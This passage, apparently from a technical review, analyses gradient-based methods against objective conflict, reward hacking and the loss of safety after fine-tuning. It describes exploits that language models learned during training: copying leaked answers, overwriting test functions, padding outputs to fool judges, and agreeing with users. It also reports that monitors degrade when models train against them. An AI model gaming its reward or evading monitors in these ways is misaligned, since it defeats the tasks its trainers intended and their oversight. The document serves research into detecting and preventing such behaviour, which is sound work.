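Cov(r_m, s) = λ_m Var(r_m) + Σ λ_j Cov(r_m, r_j), summed over the other objectives j

The variance term is never negative, and it appears only because the training score includes the objective. A proxy reward excludes the intended objective, leaving only the covariance with the proxy, so a negative sign should appear sooner. The misses are therefore evidence against the idealised update, but the signal might detect more declines in proxy training than it did here.

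In some runs, the covariance was larger when performance improved faster. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy covariance averaged 0.057 while accuracy was rising and 0.0091 once it had levelled off. But the covariance averaged 0.0081 while the MBPP pass rate was declining, so a trainer could not use a value of that size to tell a plateau from a decline.

### COVER: raising the weight of a struggling objective

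Lu and Jiang built a controller on this signal. After each update, COVER does the following:

1. It computes the covariance between each objective's reward and the clipped advantages within each prompt, and averages over the batch.
2. It smooths the result with a moving average in which the new batch counts for a tenth.
3. It compares the smoothed covariance with a target chosen in advance.
4. If the covariance is below the target, it multiplies the objective's weight by a factor slightly above 1 that grows with the shortfall. Otherwise it leaves the weight alone.

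Weights never decrease, though raising one objective's weight reduces the others' share. The method doesn't need a separate gradient for each objective, so it adds almost no computation to training.

Its success depends on the target. On MATH-500 with the small Qwen2.5 base model, the accuracy covariance usually lay between 0.05 and 0.16. These are averages over three seeds:

| Accuracy target | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Final share of weight on accuracy |
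|---|---|---|---|
| None (Linear) | 0.358 | 0.149 | 33% |
| 0.15 | 0.351 | 0.165 | 38% |
| 0.20 | 0.389 | 0.128 | 46% |
| 0.40 | 0.435 | 0.101 | 74% |

At the default target of 0.15, COVER did no better than Linear. It looks better in a comparison based on single runs, where it lost only 0.04 from its peak on this model. At 0.20 and above, the covariance never reached the target, so the controller raised the accuracy weight at every step instead of reacting to signs of trouble. A fixed schedule might have done the same. The gain also came with a loss of conciseness, which fell from 0.959 to 0.859 as responses grew from 116 tokens to 189.

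A comparison on IFEval gives some support to the idea that timing matters. Compared with COVER, fixing the weights at COVER's averages lowered the instruction-following score from 0.714 to 0.676 but raised the helpfulness score from 0.729 to 0.764.

COVER works best against a slow decline. On MBPP, it cut the drop in pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090. On XSum, it raised the coverage weight at every step, but coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps, when its share of the weight had reached only 35 per cent. Coverage ended at the same level as under Linear. On the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, only a low target of 0.10 reliably reduced the drop, and a target of 0.40 made it larger.

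COVER scores every rollout on every objective, which would include the intended one, so a trainer who has only a proxy cannot use it as it stands.

### Low-conflict data that still weakened refusals

Fine-tuning a safe model on harmless data is closer to the proxy problem, because safety declines and the training loss doesn't include it. Earlier work attributed this decline to a few examples whose gradients conflict with safety. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether avoiding those examples would keep a model safe.

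They started from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and two versions of it with extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. Both versions refused every request in a benchmark of harmful prompts. After fine-tuning each of the models on 100 ordinary instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset, they asked another language model to judge the responses to the harmful prompts.

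The low-conflict examples were the candidates whose answers had gradients with the lowest cosine similarity to a gradient from harmful training data. The test was repeated with a different selection method, taken from earlier work on unusual benign examples. The table gives the share of unsafe responses.

| Safety training | Before fine-tuning | 100 random examples | Low conflict, by cosine | Low conflict, other method |
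|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 examples | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| About 10,000 examples | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing low-conflict data by cosine reduced the damage in all three models, in one by 29 percentage points. The other method reduced it in two models and increased it in the third. Neither method kept any of the three models safe. Guo and colleagues state that conflict affects how severe the damage is but is not required for it. This fits the results better than the earlier claim, in their introduction, that low-conflict and random data do comparable damage.

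Their ranking does not measure conflict with safety directly. An example can be unlike harmful data and still have a gradient that points away from refusing. The selection is also relative, so even the 100 lowest-ranked examples may conflict with safety. Finally, the ranking uses gradients from before fine-tuning, which could change a good deal over the 25 updates (five passes through the data in batches of 20).

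The explanation that Guo and colleagues prefer rests on curvature. They measure how far a model has moved from its safe behaviour by the KL divergence between its old and new responses to harmful prompts. For a small change Δθ, this is approximately

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher matrix, which describes how quickly the response probabilities change in each direction. The divergence is at its minimum of zero in the safe model, so its gradient there is zero and the expansion has no first-order term. A gradient measurement at the start would therefore show no conflict with any update, even though any movement in a curved direction does harm. If all 25 updates moved the model equally far along one such direction, the total harm would be 625 times that of the first update.

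This part of the argument is sound and fits the results for low-rank adapters, which restrict how the parameters can change. When the model was trained on 256 safety examples and then fine-tuned on 100 examples, using an adapter reduced unsafe responses from 85.7 to 24.5 per cent. With 5,000 examples, it reduced them only from 74.8 to 58.8 per cent.

Guo and colleagues locate the damage in the last layers, which they describe as routing a harmful request to a refusal. After fine-tuning, the largest curvature in one part of the last layer was 11.2 times as high as before for refusals, but only 1.2 times as high for science questions. But they estimate curvature from the squared gradients of the refusal's log-probability, which grow when a refusal becomes less likely, so the increase could be a result of the damage. Copying the last layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one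 restored 96.9 per cent of its preference for refusing. Little computation follows the last layer, so this would probably happen wherever the damage was.

Their evidence that the model keeps its knowledge of harmful requests is better. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, training on ten safety examples brought unsafe responses back to zero. Without further training, starting the response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut unsafe responses from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in one model.

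### Conflict inside single attention heads

A cosine over the whole model can also hide conflict in some parts by averaging it with the rest. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the angle separately for each attention head, one of the parallel units in each layer that determine which earlier words the model draws on. For each head, they compared the gradient for refusing 500 harmful prompts with the gradient for answering 500 general-knowledge questions. They then sorted the heads into four equal groups. The group averages, converted from their conflict score to cosines, are as follows.

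| Model | Most conflict | Second group | Third group | Least conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.26 | −0.04 | +0.10 | +0.34 |
| Qwen | −0.14 | −0.02 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Mistral | −0.22 | −0.02 | +0.10 | +0.32 |

The cosines averaged over all heads lie between 0.01 and 0.05, which looks like no conflict. Sorting the heads exaggerates the spread, because the outer groups collect the heads with the largest measurement errors. A whole-model cosine would give more weight to heads with larger gradients, so it could differ from this average.

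The inner product over the whole model is the sum of the inner products over its parts. If the parts cancel, a small step along the raw gradient leaves the other objective unchanged at first order, but an optimizer's rescaling can undo the cancellation. A trainer who looks only at the total also can't tell which heads conflict and leave them out of the update.

Cai and colleagues tested that option by training one group of heads for safety and freezing the rest. They measured the general ability lost per point of safety gained. This ratio was 0.21 on Llama, 0.16 on Qwen and 0.13 on Mistral for the group with the least conflict, compared with 0.34, 1.19 and 0.55 for the group with the most. The angle did not consistently predict the ratio for the groups in between. On Qwen, the third group had the highest ratio, 1.61, even though its cosine was slightly positive. On Llama, the angle did not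 predict the loss on general-knowledge questions.

Multiplying each head's conflict score by a measure of how much general ability depends on that head, found by switching heads off one at a time, improved predictions. Training the lowest-scoring quarter of heads left Qwen with an average of 73.3 on general tests, against 54.8 for the highest-scoring quarter and 70.5 for a random quarter. However, the ranking depends on the data used to compute it. When school mathematics problems replaced general-knowledge questions, the lowest-scoring quarter was no longer the best choice on Llama, averaging 54.7 against 62.1 for the next quarter. The study covers only the heads' query parameters, a small part of the model.

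Objectives can also interfere inside a reward model, before it is used to train another model. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Models trained on both often did worse than those trained on one. Nearly half of the neurons associated with the two objectives were shared. Replacing these neurons' activations in a combined model with those from a helpfulness-only or harmlessness-only model pushed it in opposite directions. This evidence comes from activations rather than gradients, but it too places the interference in a small part of the network.

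### Whether conflict is common, sufficient or necessary

How common conflict is depends on the unit of measurement. Lu and Jiang rarely found it between whole-model gradients, while about half of the heads in Cai and colleagues' study fell in groups with a negative average. Noise alone would also put half of the heads in such groups, so the clearly negative average of the most conflicted quarter is more informative, though it still needs to be measured again on fresh data.

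Guo and colleagues call conflict a sufficient but not a necessary cause of the collapse in safety. A conflict between the intended gradient and the actual parameter update is sufficient for a decline in that step, if the step is short enough. Later steps can reverse the decline, so conflict is not sufficient for a decline over a whole run.

Necessity depends on where one looks. For a smooth objective, the total change over a run is exactly the sum of the inner products along the path that the parameters take:

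J_I(θ_end) − J_I(θ_start) = ∫ ⟨g_I(θ), dθ⟩

The intended objective can decline over training only if its gradient has a negative inner product with the actual parameter movement somewhere on the path. This includes cases where a model loses refusals after fine-tuning on low-conflict data. The conflict need not exist at the starting point, and the raw gradients on the training prompts need not have a negative cosine.

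## Gradient signals in runs that exploit their reward

Three recent methods use gradients or weight changes in runs where a language model learns to exploit its reward, and all three reportedly reduce hacking. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) group a model's reasoning traces by their gradients, a method they call GRIFT (*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*). Deng and colleagues track the direction a model's weights have moved and confine updates to a subspace learned from clean data. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues penalise the length of the proxy gradient (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). None of the three methods measures the angle between the proxy gradient and the gradient of the intended objective.

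| Method | What it computes | What it compares this with | Trusted information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIFT | The gradient of each reasoning trace | Gradients of other traces from the same model | Labels for 32 traces |
| Drift measurement | The main direction of weight change so far | The same direction at an earlier checkpoint | None |
| Trusted-direction projection | The proxy gradient of each weight matrix | A subspace of weight changes from clean training | Clean examples |
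| Gradient regularisation | The length of the proxy gradient | Nothing | None |

### Fingerprints of reasoning traces

GRIFT looks for hacking that a reader of the text could miss. In its mathematics task, BigMath, each prompt contains the correct answer disguised as a problem ID. The model can copy that answer and write a plausible derivation around it. The method works as follows:

1. It picks the five layers where the model's internal representation changes most from one layer to the next.
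2. It adds small trainable adapters to those layers and computes the gradient of the trace's log-probability with respect to the adapters' parameters.
3. It compresses this gradient to 1,024 numbers by a random projection and scales the result to length 1. This is the fingerprint.
4. It splits the fingerprints into two clusters.
5. An expert reads the 16 traces nearest the centre of each cluster and decides which cluster contains the hacking. In the experiments, a strong language model played the expert.
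6. Each trace gets a score that depends on how much closer it lies to the hacking cluster than to the other.

Apart from its sign, the gradient in step 2 is the ∇ log π term of the policy gradient, restricted to the adapters. Ordinary training multiplies these terms by their advantages and averages them, whereas GRIFT analyzes each one separately. Since every fingerprint has length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so clustering groups traces whose gradients point in similar directions.

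Two clusters can be easy to separate without opposing each other. An analysis by Moya and colleagues makes the difference precise for a verifier that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. Let p_G be the probability of a correct answer and p_H that of an accepted error, and let s_G and s_H be the averages of ∇ log π over each group. The proxy gradient is then p_G s_G + p_H s_H, and the intended gradient is p_G s_G. Their inner product is negative only if

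⟨s_G, s_H⟩ < −(p_G / p_H) ‖s_G‖²

If correct answers are nine times as common as exploits, the left side has to be below −9‖s_G‖². If the two are equally common, it only has to be below −‖s_G‖². In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness rose throughout when exploits made up 10 per cent of accepted answers at the start, rose and then fell at 30 per cent, and fell from the start at 50 per cent. GRIFT has most of what is needed for this test, but step 3 discards the gradient lengths, which the inequality depends on.

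#### Detection

Besides BigMath, Wang and colleagues tested programming problems with a similar leak and AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic questions where a model can earn reward by guessing. For the two tasks with leaked answers, they labelled a response as hacking if it was correct with the right hint but failed when they substituted a wrong hint. For AR-LSAT, a strong model judged whether the reasoning was sound.

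They compared GRIFT with two baselines. CoT-Monitor is a language model that reads the trace. TRACE cuts the trace short at several points and asks for the answer, because a model that can already answer near the beginning probably didn't work the answer out. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged traces that are hacks with the share of hacks that get flagged, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. GRIFT scored around 0.8 on both AR-LSAT and programming. TRACE scored about 0.6 on both, and CoT-Monitor scored 0.4 on AR-LSAT and 0.1 on programming. On BigMath the two baselines reached at most 0.53 and 0.43 in the early steps. The next table also shows results for the same kind of clustering on the activations of the same five layers, or on an embedding of the text.

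| BigMath training step | GRIFT | Clustered activations | Clustered text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

By step 20, 92 per cent of responses were hacks. Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse in GRIFT's score to this imbalance, since its clustering tends to form groups of similar size. That explanation is incomplete, because even a random split into halves would score about 0.65 at finding hacks, and flagging everything would score 0.96. A score of 0.16 is about what a random split would get at finding the few genuine traces, so the figure may measure detection of genuine traces instead. In any case, GRIFT needs many traces of both kinds, which limits it to the middle of a run. It would also miss an exploit that the model had barely begun to sample.

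The labelling in step 5 ranks the clusters more reliably than it measures how clean they are. On the programming task, the expert model labelled 94 to 100 per cent of the inspected traces in the better cluster as genuine, but swapping the hints gave a share of 55 to 59 per cent. The other cluster was about 9 per cent genuine, so the ranking was right, but a trainer who treated the better cluster as clean would have kept many hacks.

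#### Filtering training data

Wang and colleagues also used the scores to choose training data. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking became dominant, sampled new responses to the training problems, and kept those with correct final answers. They then fine-tuned the model on a subset chosen by GRIFT, by TRACE or at random. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the first two tasks, it counts only answers that pass the hint test.

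| Training | BigMath | Programming | AR-LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning continued | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Stopped early | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Stopped early, then random subset | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Stopped early, then TRACE subset | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Stopped early, then GRIFT subset | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |
| Trained without the leak | 48.4 | 36.5 | – |

On BigMath, the full procedure ended 31 points above uninterrupted training, but stopping early accounts for 25 of those points. Choosing the data by fingerprint instead of at random added 5 points on BigMath, 7 on programming and 5 on AR-LSAT. The test sets have 440, 271 and 230 problems, so each of these gains is about one to two standard errors. The gains are more persuasive together than individually because all three are positive. The procedure's 2-point lead over TRACE on BigMath could easily be chance.

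### Drift in the direction of the weights

Deng and colleagues worked with the same leaked-answer version of BigMath and the same model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They start from the total change in a weight matrix since the beginning of training, ΔW_t = W_t − W_0, and decompose it by singular value decomposition:

ΔW_t = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with the largest σ first

Each term adds a multiple of u to the layer's output in response to a pattern v in the layer's input. The drift measure is the absolute cosine between u₁ at step 20 and u₁ at step 80. It averaged about 0.8 across layers in a clean run, an angle of about 37 degrees, and about 0.6 in the hacking run, or about 53 degrees. In some layers of the hacking run, it fell below 0.1.

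This compares a run with its own past and does not estimate the intended gradient, so a model that discovered a better legitimate method at step 40 might turn just as sharply. In the hacking run, the proxy reward also reached about 0.9 within about 50 steps. The interval from step 20 to step 80 therefore includes both the period when the shortcut took over and a later period when most rollouts on a prompt earned the same reward and contributed little but noise. Some of the turning may come from that loss of signal.

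*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) measured activations instead and found almost no movement. It compared activations to find directions for three concepts, and these directions had cosines of at least 0.99 between the original model and the trained ones, including a model that had learned to hack. The two results are compatible because the change in the weights can turn sharply while staying small relative to the weights, which leaves the model's representations almost unchanged. Trainers can therefore find a direction for "taking a shortcut" before training and still use it to score rollouts later.

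#### Confining updates to a trusted subspace

The correction that Deng and colleagues propose uses outside information. They train the model briefly on clean examples, decompose the resulting weight change, and keep its K leading output directions as the columns of a matrix U. During reinforcement learning they replace the proxy gradient G of each weight matrix with

G∥ = U Λ Uᵀ G

Here Λ is a diagonal matrix that weights each direction by its share of the sum of the K singular values, α_i = σ_i / (σ₁ + … + σ_K). The method discards everything outside the subspace, whereas projection against a single reference gradient removes only the conflicting component.

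The formula does not check whether the remaining part of the update agrees with the clean training. With K = 1, an update that exactly reversed the main clean change would pass through unchanged. The formula also leaves the input patterns v unrestricted, so the model may still learn to produce a trusted kind of output in response to the leaked answer. The subspace restricts only what the update can write into the layer's output, so it protects against the shortcut only if the shortcut needs output directions that clean training did not use.

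| Method | Peak true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The true reward comes from an evaluation without the leak. The contrast after two epochs is large, but part of it probably comes from slower learning. Ordinary training reached 0.505 before it collapsed, so stopping it at its peak would have left it only 0.02 to 0.04 below the projected runs. With 1,498 problems held out, the standard error of a single evaluation is about 0.013. Two epochs is also a favourable place to stop, because the batch settings imply about 190 steps by then, and Deng and colleagues report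 that the runs with K = 5 and K = 10 stayed free of hacking until step 200. Only the run with K = 1 kept its proxy reward below the hacking level for all 400 steps.

Slower learning is unlikely to be the full explanation, since the projected runs did learn the task, peaking at least as high as ordinary training. But if projection had slowed everything equally, the result could look much the same, because the model would learn the task first and find the shortcut later. The study has no run with a lower learning rate and none with a random subspace of the same size, and either would help separate the explanations. The effect of projection also depends on the optimizer. Most of a gradient lies outside a small subspace, so under plain gradient ascent projection would shorten the steps considerably. Adam would undo most of that shortening, but its rescaling would also turn the step partly out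 of the trusted subspace.

Deng and colleagues call their work a preliminary study. I consider it good evidence that the method delays one exploit, but weak evidence about why it does.

### Penalising the length of the gradient

Gradient regularisation changes what training maximises:

J_P(θ) − γ ‖∇J_P(θ)‖²

The second term steers training away from places where the proxy reward is steep. Ackermann and colleagues link steepness to the proxy's accuracy in three steps. First, penalising the gradient favours flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters reduce the reward only slightly. Second, if these changes also shift the model's outputs only slightly, the proxy reward cannot differ greatly between similar outputs that the model is likely to produce. Third, if the true reward varies gradually, similar outputs have similar true rewards, so a proxy that scores them very differently must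 be wrong about them.

The last step yields a bound. Call a pair of outputs sharp if they lie within distance δ of each other and their proxy rewards differ by more than K. Let the true reward change by at most L per unit of distance, with K greater than Lδ, and let σ be the logistic function. The proxy's loss at predicting preferences then exceeds the true reward's loss by at least

2 (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × probability that the model produces a sharp pair

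If K is 2, Lδ is 0.1 and a tenth of the pairs are sharp, the excess is at least 0.025. Sharp pairs prove that the proxy is inaccurate, but their absence doesn't prove that it is accurate, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that the penalty could favour a maximum that is flat and wrong. The second step also assumes outputs that vary continuously with Gaussian noise. Text doesn't vary this way, and since a single wrong digit can ruin a proof, it is unclear what measure of distance between texts would ensure that the true reward changes gradually.

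The two-output model from the section on the first-order test illustrates the penalty's effect. Suppose the exploit has probability p and earns 1 more proxy reward than the good output, and the only parameter is the log-odds of the exploit. The slope of the proxy reward is then p(1 − p). With γ = 10, an exploit that starts at 1 per cent climbs to about 6 per cent and stops, because beyond that point the penalty would grow faster than the reward. An exploit that starts above about 40 per cent still takes over. With γ below about 5, the penalty only slows the takeover. The calculation doesn't use the intended values of the two outputs, so the same penalty would also hold back a rare output that deserved its higher reward.

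#### Results with and without the penalty

In a summarisation experiment with a large reward model as the true reward, the gradient norm and the proxy's preference loss fell together late in each round of training. Ackermann and colleagues then compared three kinds of training, tuning the strength of each penalty. The first column below gives win rates against reference answers, with the same language model supplying the preferences and judging the outcome. The other three columns give accuracy on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. For two of them, a small language model that could see the true answer judged the responses, and for the last, a rule checked the answer and its format.

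| Training | Win rate, 3B model | GSM8K, judge, 0.5B | GSM8K, judge, 1.5B | GSM8K, rule, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

The penalty helps most when the judge supplies the reward. Without it, the half-billion-parameter model learned to get high scores from the judge with stray brackets and invented HTML tags, and the gradient norm rose as the hacking began. The penalty roughly doubled that model's accuracy, but ordinary training with the rule reached 52.1 per cent, so a better reward still helped more than the penalty. The method estimates the extra term from a second gradient taken a short distance away. This lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase in a run where generating the rollouts took 7.4 seconds.

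Other researchers got worse results from gradient regularisation. In the experiments by Deng and colleagues, it only postponed the collapse. In a simulation with a neural policy, Moya and colleagues found that it let the probability of accepted errors rise, whereas a correction built from audited labels lowered it. These baselines may have been less carefully tuned, but the type of exploit could also explain the difference. Copying a leaked answer is a simple behaviour that small parameter changes would hardly disturb, so it may be a flat maximum, while fooling a judge with odd formatting seems more fragile. The penalty depends on the length of the proxy gradient, which contains no information about correctness, so it can help only where the exploits happen to be steep.

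### Checks on behaviour

A more direct method is to have a monitor inspect each rollout. The trainer then either subtracts a penalty from the reward of a flagged rollout or excludes that rollout from the update. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and ten seeds per setting. In their programming task, the model could overwrite the function that tested its code. A medical task rewarded agreement with a patient's wrong suggestion, and a biography task rewarded extra facts even when they were false. The monitors were a judge, which is a larger language model that reads the output, and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's activations.

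Simple penalties failed in most programming runs. Monitors generally become less reliable once a model trains against them. Simulated monitors that were right 70 or 90 per cent of the time, with random errors, did at least as well as real monitors of similar accuracy.

The 90 per cent monitor can work because it makes an exploit earn less on average than an honest attempt. A program earns 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and a flag subtracts 3. An exploit therefore earns 0.5 when caught and 3.5 when missed, or 0.8 on average. An honest attempt, which succeeded about 35 per cent of the time, earned about 1.25 after allowing for false alarms. Because the monitor corrects the proxy reward, the proxy gradient no longer favours the exploit, and the trainer does not need to compare gradients.

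Wong and colleagues then improved the design by lowering the threshold for flagging and using easier training problems. They also used a stronger judge and switched the probe from penalties to screening. In the medical task, both monitors reduced hacking by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography task, the improved judge reduced it by 86 points and the improved probe by only 9. The probe had caught 68 per cent of the hacks in its own training data but about 30 per cent of those that emerged in the run. Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. Hacking occurred in 60 per cent of unmonitored runs on the easiest set of programming problems, compared with 100 per cent on the hardest.

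#### Stress tests and falling correlation

Instead of judging single rollouts, a trainer can test whether the scorer still deserves trust. Akter, Shihab and Sharma do this in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2026). They rewrite an output in two ways, once changing its format and keeping the content, and once changing the content and keeping the format. If the score drops by Δ_format in the first case and Δ_content in the second, the test statistic is approximately

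Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content)

A value near 1 means the score depended mostly on presentation. A second detector tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, and a third looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning.

While a model trained against a GPT-4 judge, the correlation fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth, and the detector raised an alarm at the fourth. Across all conditions, alarms came a median of three checkpoints before the model's win rate with human raters fell below one half. The combined system had an F1 of 0.734, against 0.694 without the stress test. The share of cases each check caught shows that the checks were useful for different cases, which the average obscures.

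| Exploit | Stress test | Correlation tracking | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format tricks | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident hallucination | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with the user | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

Correlation tracking is closely related to the covariance law, under which a small step helps when proxy reward and intended value vary together over the model's outputs. Human raters were already seeing worse answers at a correlation of 0.61, which is still strongly positive. A correlation that pools outputs from different prompts can stay positive after the covariance within prompts has turned negative. Akter and colleagues raise the alarm when the correlation falls unusually far, even if it is still positive. That seems wise, but the threshold has to be set from experience because it can't be derived from the covariance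 law.

### What gradients add

The most direct evidence that gradients carry extra information comes from the GRIFT paper, where gradients beat activations from the same layers by 0.06 to 0.12 in the first 15 steps. However, the activation baselines may have been weak. A linear classifier trained on those activations scored only 0.49, below unsupervised clustering of the same activations, which suggests that something went wrong in its training. Activation monitors can also raise an alarm before the model has finished writing, as *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes, whereas GRIFT needs a complete trace and a backward pass through part of the network.

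None of this tests a reference gradient. A trainer with the trusted labels to compute one could usually take the simpler option of using them to measure the model's performance directly. In the BigMath runs of Deng and colleagues, true reward under ordinary training fell from a peak of 0.505 to 0.190 after one epoch. With a few hundred trusted problems, a trainer could have noticed the fall, saved the best checkpoint and stopped. Estimating a gradient well enough to detect a conflict at a single step is much harder.

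Unlike an evaluation or a judge, a gradient can estimate how training on one rollout will change the model's other outputs. Suppose a program solves its problem correctly but also needlessly redefines the function that tests it. A monitor for wrong answers and an evaluation of correctness would both pass it, but training on it teaches the model to redefine test functions. The inner product between that rollout's contribution to the update and a reference gradient could reveal the harm if the trusted data includes problems where redefining the function leads to a wrong solution. Testing this would require computing these inner products in a run where the model learns to hack, then checking whether they identify harmful rollouts that a good judge had passed. None of the experiments above makes that comparison.

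## Removing the conflicting part of an update by projection

When a proxy update conflicts with a reference gradient, a trainer can discard the whole update, as Du and colleagues' rule does with an auxiliary gradient. Projection removes only the part of the update that points against the reference gradient. Several groups have used projection on language models, mostly to keep a model safe while it learns something else. Those models learned from fixed examples rather than from a reward they could exploit, so the results are only indirect evidence about reward hacking.

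### How PCGrad works

PCGrad, the projection method of Yu and colleagues, does the following at each training step:

1. It computes a gradient for every task in the batch.
2. For each task, it copies the gradient and compares the copy with the other tasks' gradients, one at a time and in random order.
3. Whenever the copy g_i has a negative inner product with another task's gradient g_j, it replaces the copy with g_i − (⟨g_i, g_j⟩ / ‖g_j‖²) g_j, which is at right angles to g_j.
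4. It adds up the adjusted copies and passes the sum to the optimizer.

The order of the projections matters when there are three or more tasks, because removing a conflict with one task can bring back a conflict already removed with another if those two tasks also conflict with each other. A random order treats all tasks alike on average, and it did significantly better than a fixed order on a set of 50 robot tasks.

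For two tasks, Yu and colleagues prove a convergence result. They assume that both losses are convex (bowl-shaped), that the gradient of the combined loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that the learning rate α is at most 1/L. Each step on which the tasks conflict then lowers the combined loss by at least

½ α (1 − cos²) ‖g₁ + g₂‖²

Training converges either to the minimum of the combined loss or to a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed. At such a point, projection removes both gradients entirely, so the parameters stop moving even if the combined loss could still fall. Yu and colleagues argue that noise in the batches makes exactly opposed gradients unlikely in practice.

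### Projecting only the proxy gradient

When two tasks matter equally, it is reasonable to stop where their gradients point in exactly opposite directions, since any further step would improve one task at the other's expense. With a proxy and its target, however, PCGrad would remove any part of the intended gradient that lowers the proxy reward, including the part that trains the model to give up an exploit. A trainer should therefore project only the proxy gradient.

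In the running example, the proxy gradient is (3, 1) and the intended gradient is (−1, 2). Their inner product is −1 and the intended gradient has a squared length of 5, so the projected proxy gradient is

(3, 1) + (1/5) × (−1, 2) = (2.8, 1.4)

The next table compares this update with the alternatives. The last two columns give the first-order change in each objective per unit of learning rate.

| Update | Direction | Proxy reward | Intended objective |
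|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy gradient | (3, 1) | +10 | −1 |
| Projected proxy gradient | (2.8, 1.4) | +9.8 | 0 |
| Plain sum of both gradients | (2, 3) | +9 | +4 |
| PCGrad, both projected | (2.1, 3.5) | +9.8 | +4.9 |
| Projected proxy gradient plus intended gradient | (1.8, 3.4) | +8.8 | +5 |

Projection here keeps 98 per cent of the proxy gain and removes all of the first-order harm. In general, it keeps 1 − cos² of the proxy gain, which falls to 19 per cent when the cosine is −0.9. At that cosine, PCGrad would also lose 81 per cent of the first-order gain from the intended gradient, while one-sided projection keeps all of it.

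*Careful with that Scalpel* (Hsieh, Thornton and colleagues, 2024) derives a one-sided rule for combining the gradients of a main objective and an auxiliary one. The update must improve the main objective as fast as the main gradient alone would, to first order, and must give the auxiliary gradient a positive weight. The only solution is the main gradient plus a multiple of the auxiliary gradient's component perpendicular to the main gradient. The paper's method, Bloop, therefore removes the auxiliary gradient's parallel component even when the two gradients agree, whereas PCGrad would keep it.

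None of these rules controls curvature. Suppose the smoothness constant L of the intended objective is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. For the step (2.8, 1.4), the first-order term in the earlier guarantee is zero, and the curvature term is

½ × 1 × 0.1² × 9.8 = 0.049

The guarantee thus allows the intended objective to fall by up to 0.049, compared with 0.15 for the unprojected step. Near a peak of the intended objective, where curvature is mostly negative, a model that keeps stepping at right angles to the intended gradient will drift downhill. Shorter steps reduce this drift because the allowed fall per step is proportional to the square of the learning rate. Covering the same distance in ten times as many steps therefore cuts the total allowed fall to a tenth. Adding a tenth of the intended gradient to the step also works, because it contributes a first-order gain of 0.05, just enough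 to outweigh the worst-case fall.

Adam's rescaling and momentum can also bring the conflict back, so it is safer to project the optimizer's final step than the gradient.

The calculation above also shows how close projection is to simply mixing in trusted data. Removing the conflicting part of (3, 1) meant adding 0.2 times the intended gradient. If r is the reference gradient and the method also trains on the trusted data with weight ρ, the full update on a conflicting step is

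g_P + (ρ + |⟨g_P, r⟩| / ‖r‖²) r

Plain mixing uses the weight ρ alone, so with a single reference gradient, projection is mixing with a weight that rises as the conflict gets worse. To show that projection itself helps, an experiment has to compare it with mixing at a well-chosen weight.

### SafeGrad: keeping refusals during fine-tuning

Some companies fine-tune models on data that their customers supply, and a few harmful examples in that data can undo a model's safety training. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses one-sided projection as a defence. The company holds 100 trusted prompts. At each step, the method computes a gradient from the customer's data and an alignment gradient. If the two conflict, it projects the conflicting part out of the customer's gradient. It then adds the alignment gradient with a weight of 1. The alignment loss is the KL divergence between the original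 and current models' responses to the trusted prompts.

The measured cosine fell as the harmful share of the customer's data rose, from 0.02 when the data was clean to −0.05 when a quarter of it was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. Sampling noise may have pulled every value closer to zero.

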